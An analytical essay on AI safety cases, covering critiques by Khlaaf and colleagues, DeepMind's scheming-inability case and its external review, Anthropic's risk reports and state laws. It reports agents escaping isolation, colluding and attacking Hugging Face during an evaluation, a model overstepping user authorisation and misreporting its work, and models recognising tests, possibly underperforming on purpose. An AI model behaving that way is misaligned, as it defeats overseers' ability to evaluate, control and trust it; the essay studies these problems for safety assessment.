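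The nuclear precedent is messier than this suggests. Starr, who proposed the limit, had himself worked on commercial nuclear power. According to Guerra and Khlaaf, the 1975 study that first quantified the risk of severe reactor accidents relied on uncertain data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes, and the US regulator moved away from it in 1979. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that agreeing on thresholds can take decades. Developers are releasing models now, so any threshold for them will have to be provisional. A regulator could still set it, which would at least stop a company from both choosing the limit and judging whether its own model meets it.

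Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that developers' claims are too vague to check. A promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" means little without a definition of catastrophe and a figure for how likely one may acceptably be. The criticism is fair, but Khlaaf's own method cannot yet supply such figures. She acknowledged in 2023 that working out an AI system's probability of failure was an unsolved problem, and left it outside the scope of her paper. Assessors can use her method to rank hazards, but not to show that a system meets a numerical threshold.

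The pair are too optimistic about confirmation bias in safety cases. They say engineers have "long" dealt with it by recording challenges to the argument, but work by Hawkins and by Gohar and colleagues suggests that this practice is not yet reliable.

### Can open-ended use be the stated setting?

The developer of a public chatbot cannot list everything people will do with it, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it does not have to. They say the stated setting can be widespread, open-ended use, and the developer should specify who has access to the model and how. Their proposal covers only catastrophic harm. Their illustration of it includes the sort of number Khlaaf wants, treating a model's risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

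A developer could not establish so low a figure by observation, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. It would have to argue instead from what the model cannot do. In the illustration, experts identify the capabilities a model would need to cause a catastrophe, and the developer produces evidence that its model lacks them. If the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it does not matter which of its millions of users asks for that help.

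This would need much broader evidence than a single use would. The developer would need a convincing list of the routes to catastrophe and a justification for each capability limit. It would also need tests in which skilled people tried hard to get dangerous results from the model. Models can improve after release as users find better prompts and build software around them, so Buhl and colleagues include a margin for a year of such improvement. Once improvements have used up the margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

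For a weak model, the argument that it cannot cause a catastrophe is a good answer to Khlaaf. It does not help the hospital, because such a model can still leave out a drug allergy. Once a model acquires a dangerous capability, the developer must instead show that its safeguards will hold against anyone who tries to get round them, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more capable systems.

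### The Hugging Face break-in

Khlaaf and Myers West reject some of these concerns altogether. They call both "existential" risks from AI and the idea that models might act autonomously to cause harm speculative. In their view, nobody can verify such claims, so safety engineers cannot use them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, the independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them.

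In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* (2026), Anirudh Dinesh blamed a chain of poor human decisions and rejected the idea of a rogue AI escaping. But human error doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour by the agents. People failed to deal with the Nimrod's hot duct, but the duct itself was also a hazard.

The incident shows that AI agents can leave the setting their developer intended and harm an outside organisation. Anyone planning a similar evaluation should include this hazard in the safety case. Khlaaf's method can account for it, since she wrote in 2023 that an operational design domain helps assessors see how a system might escape its "safety envelope". After the break-in, OpenAI could hardly claim that these agents were incapable of a cyberattack, which is an argument of the kind that Buhl and colleagues sketch.

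A single incident during an evaluation does not show that AI could cause human extinction, that the agents wanted to hurt anyone, or how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. Khlaaf has not changed her mind about extinction. In November 2026, according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page, she told WIRED that real safety concerns were distinct from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She can keep that distinction without contradiction, but autonomous behaviour by AI agents now belongs among the real concerns.

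### When AI writes the safety documents

Khlaaf's recent work is about using AI to write safety documents. Microsoft and the nuclear company Westinghouse, among others, have promoted language models as a way to speed up nuclear licensing. Khlaaf and her co-author Sofia Guerra support nuclear energy, according to AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, but they think these plans are based on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. An operator writes a safety case so that the people responsible for a plant's risks will understand and control them. If a model writes it, the operator may get the document without the understanding. The Nimrod's safety case had the same defect even though people wrote it.

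Supporters of the technology reply that experts will check the drafts. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that people tend to trust computer output too readily (automation bias) and that subtle errors are hard to find in fluent text. They expect thorough checking to take longer than writing the document by hand. They cite a March 2025 NASA review that found no good evidence that language models could write parts of a safety case properly, and no studies of how automation affects the people who supervise it.

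Some of their other evidence is too old to show much about the models of late 2026. They mention that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got fewer than half the answers right in a test of factual questions, and that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower in early 2025. Their argument about understanding does not depend on these figures, and would apply even to a model that made very few mistakes.

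The US Department of Energy has since tried the idea. According to fissionstack's *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, an AI system turned an existing safety analysis of a generic reactor into 208 pages of licensing material in one day, which would normally take a human team four to six weeks. American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* describes what appears to be the same trial, and reports that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. An operator who confused the two could run a plant too close to danger. The department plans to build a review tool to record and resolve such discrepancies.

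The AI system in this trial rewrote an existing analysis, so the trial does not show whether AI can do the analysis. Khlaaf fears that the department will go further. In comments reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, she said the department's plans included "the elimination of human intervention". AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* calls on the federal government to prohibit generative AI throughout the permitting process. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument supports a narrower rule, under which the operator's own engineers must do the safety analysis and be able to defend it to the regulator, whatever software they use to write it up.

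## Do the objections apply when an AI developer writes its own safety case?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes documents that closely resemble safety cases, starting with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had met a level of risk set in advance, and they were only describing the risk they found. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of setting the target after making the argument, a problem that a risk report avoids because it has no target.

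Anthropic's own rules have required risk reports since February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also explains the company's retreat from an earlier promise to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now recommends that all developers of dangerous models make "a strong argument" that those models are safe, but says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

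Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a safety case, though it isn't called one. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, and some of those into smaller ones. The first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". The seventh is that the company has done enough to identify the ways its models could cause harm.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a document that it called a safety case, and a group outside the company has since tried to find flaws in it.

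### DeepMind's claim about scheming

Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that the company has since superseded. They claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. An inability claim like this spares the developer from having to prove that the model's goals are good. The argument has two steps:

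1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Leveson. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little help from DeepMind. They worked out for themselves how a model used inside the company might lead to severe harm, searched for counterexamples, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases.

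| DeepMind's premise | Its support | The reviewers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm requires top human-level stealth. | An analogy with employees, whom ordinary oversight has nearly always stopped from sabotaging their companies | An intuition, with no worked examples or formal analysis behind it |
| Severe harm requires basic situational awareness. | Two publications, which DeepMind presents as expert consensus | The publications show only that situational awareness matters to safety and comes in degrees. |
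| The model lacks top human-level stealth. | Tests on stand-in tasks | Moderate support for poor performance on those tasks, weak support for inability in real use |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness. | Tests on stand-in tasks | The same |

The reviewers disputed the first premise by citing two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike accident is enough to refute DeepMind's statement that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, although an accident does not prove that somebody could do the same damage on purpose. Knight Capital is a poor example because the reviewers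 themselves count a financial loss as severe only above $1 billion.

Their criticism of the tests is more fundamental. DeepMind inferred from the model's behaviour on particular tasks that it lacked an ability. But a model can also fail a task because the task measures the ability poorly, or because the model lacks tools and memory it would have in real use. The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever justify a decision with so much at stake.

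Much of what they looked for was missing. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the safety case covered only the model or also the software around it. It applied the safety case to "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who run Search, Android and Gmail. It published no hazard analysis and no evidence about how the organisation manages risk, although aviation and nuclear regulators never accept product tests without such evidence. It also did not explain what would make the safety case expire. This is a serious omission because the company is working to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the argument, since they also make a model more useful.

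The reviewers could not tell what the document was for, which affects how much these gaps matter. If DeepMind relied on it when deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decision had a weak basis, but a missing hazard analysis is more forgivable in a research exercise. The reviewers applied the stricter standard, though they praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and releasing its tests. They found faults in the argument but did not show that the model was dangerous.

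### The critique from York

Barrett and colleagues thought the gaps reflected the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reach a similar view from a survey of what AI researchers have written about safety cases. These researchers justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification works only if they also adopt those industries' practices, and the York authors find that AI researchers mostly have not.

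The main difference from aerospace is timing. AI researchers tend to treat the safety case as an argument about a finished model, often simply that testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues say that an aerospace system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash.

This is a good criticism, but it assumes that safety cases work in the older industries. Habli, who co-wrote it, had conceded in 2021 that there was little evidence of their value there, so copying those industries more closely would not guarantee success.

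The York paper proposes that developers start the safety case when they start the model and maintain it until they retire the model. For each hazard, the developer would first try to eliminate it, then reduce its likelihood or severity, then record the risk that remains and name the person who accepts it. The paper's example is a model's ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the text a model learns from, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds further safeguards. Somebody then has to accept the remaining risk, along with any side effects of these measures, such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

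Their proposal is hard to apply to the worst harms. They note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, a standard risk assessment would treat the severity as infinite. They suggest using the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle, which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. But for an extinction risk, no cost would reach that limit, so somebody would still have to set a risk threshold.

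Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal that reviewers should read "risk cases" alongside safety cases, partly because Britain's defence ministry has rejected risk cases. This objection seems to confuse two different things with the same name. Haddon-Cave's Risk Case was a reformed safety case, whereas the AI proposal is for a counter-case to the safety case. DeepMind's reviewers found their counter-case useful.

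Habli and other York researchers had outlined a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A developer would consider safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical argument to the social setting, and follow established safety practice.

Anthropic already does some of what York recommends. One claim in its August report concerns whether its training methods could have given its models hidden bad goals, so the report uses evidence from development as well as from tests of the finished product.

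### Would a developer publish bad news?

People who wrote military safety cases tended to give the customer the answer it wanted. An AI developer that assesses its own model is also the customer, and it has a product to sell.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it described its work to them, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. So a developer can reach an expensive conclusion about its own model. However, a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product, so OpenAI also had some commercial reason not to release it. A harder test of the company's judgment would be a model that customers liked but that was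 dangerous in ways they would not notice.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) also reports the company's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. One resignation does not prove that any of the reports were wrong. It also does not contradict the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, since a company can have demanding tests and a poor safety culture. But readers of a safety report cannot see the culture of the company that wrote it, which is a good reason to ask developers for evidence about their organisation.

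Anthropic has also reported against its own interest. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain, but it still released the models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports, but that the August one disclosed a lot the company could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

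A developer can be candid about the facts and still make a weak argument. In the February 2026 edition of its Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, assessed that argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion. Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could haste or the difficulty of the subject.

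Writing the report may still be worthwhile. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the pilot and working with its reviewers led Anthropic to revise its account of how its models might cause harm and to change how it trains them. Lord Cullen hoped for this sort of benefit when he described an operator demonstrating safety to itself.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so they might behave better in a test than in use. Haddon-Cave and Leveson did not have to consider this problem with parts such as fuel couplings. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, describes a study in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

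A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing when the model acts on it. According to cheema's blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

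A model that recognises tests could severely weaken a safety case. Barrett and colleagues judged evidence by asking whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a well-behaved model passes a certain test 95% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then useful evidence of good behaviour, because it is almost five times as likely from the well-behaved model. But if the badly behaved model recognises 96% of tests and imitates the well-behaved model in those, it will pass about 92% of the time, and a pass will be nearly worthless as evidence. The pass rates are made up, and the calculation assumes that the model exploits every test it recognises. However, a developer cannot rule out this worst case by running more tests of the same kind.

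DeepMind's argument is especially vulnerable because it depends partly on tests showing that the model lacks situational awareness. A model with situational awareness might recognise those tests and do badly on purpose, and the reviewers complained that DeepMind had not ruled this out.

Evaluation awareness also weakens some of the evidence suggested in the York paper, which mentions work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research that cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates come from tests, so part of the drop could be due to a model behaving better because it suspects it is being tested.

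Evaluation awareness would be just as much of a problem for prescriptive regulation that required a model to pass a particular test, and the developer would not even have to explain why a pass meant that the model was safe. Anthropic does at least list evaluation awareness among the limitations of its August report. Developers can also rely on monitoring a model while it works, but AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

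### What "home-grown" means for an AI developer

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write their own safety cases. This advice was clear for the Nimrod because BAE Systems was responsible for the design and the RAF operated the aircraft. An AI developer often both designs and operates its model. When its own staff use the model, as in DeepMind's safety case, the developer is already writing a safety case for its own operations, so the advice changes nothing. When a hospital uses the model, the advice would have the hospital write the safety case, but the hospital knows only its own wards and not how the developer trained the model.

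Haddon-Cave's advice did have a sound purpose, which was to involve the people who know how the system behaves in use. For the hospital's tool, the developer should therefore supply its knowledge of the model and the hospital its knowledge of the setting. The Military Aviation Authority separates the author of a safety case from its judge, and that separation applies to AI without adjustment. Barrett and colleagues likewise want the developer to write the safety case and take responsibility for it, and outsiders to review it.

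The developer still has considerable influence over these outsiders. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and wrote a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed the arrangement, and its criticism of the February risk report shows that it is willing to disagree. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. This makes the reviewers somewhat more independent of the people who write the reports, but the arrangement is still Anthropic's own.

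### What the state laws require

Three American states have passed laws relevant to this question. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares them, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), explains the audit requirement.

| Law | In effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. |
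| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028. |

None of these duties requires a company to write a safety case. A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, and a company can publish one without arguing that any particular model is acceptably safe. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so it still writes its risk reports under its own policy.

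The Illinois audits come closest to the outside challenge that Wilkinson considers essential. But if the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will repeat the mistake of the auditors Haddon-Cave criticised.

Leveson's worry about staffing also applies. One round of review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and some of the reviewers had never worked on a safety case before. The review lasted three months, longer than the ten weeks between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. Six people working full time could do the same work in about three weeks, and Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a category of models. Regulators could therefore keep up if somebody paid for enough reviewers.

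### Do system cards escape the objections?

A developer could avoid some of this criticism by not making a safety case. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A system card that only reported test results would fit that advice. The developer would have less reason to twist the evidence because it would have no conclusion to defend.

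Developers would still choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and evaluation awareness would weaken those results just as much. Many system cards also make claims about safety as well as reporting results. For example, Anthropic described the alignment risk of its September models as "low", but the full argument for that claim is in the August risk report.

A system card is also harder to refute than a safety case. DeepMind's reviewers could cite the CrowdStrike accident as evidence against the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had written the premise down. If the company had published only its test scores, it might still have relied on that premise when deciding to use the model, but nobody outside could have pointed out that it was false.
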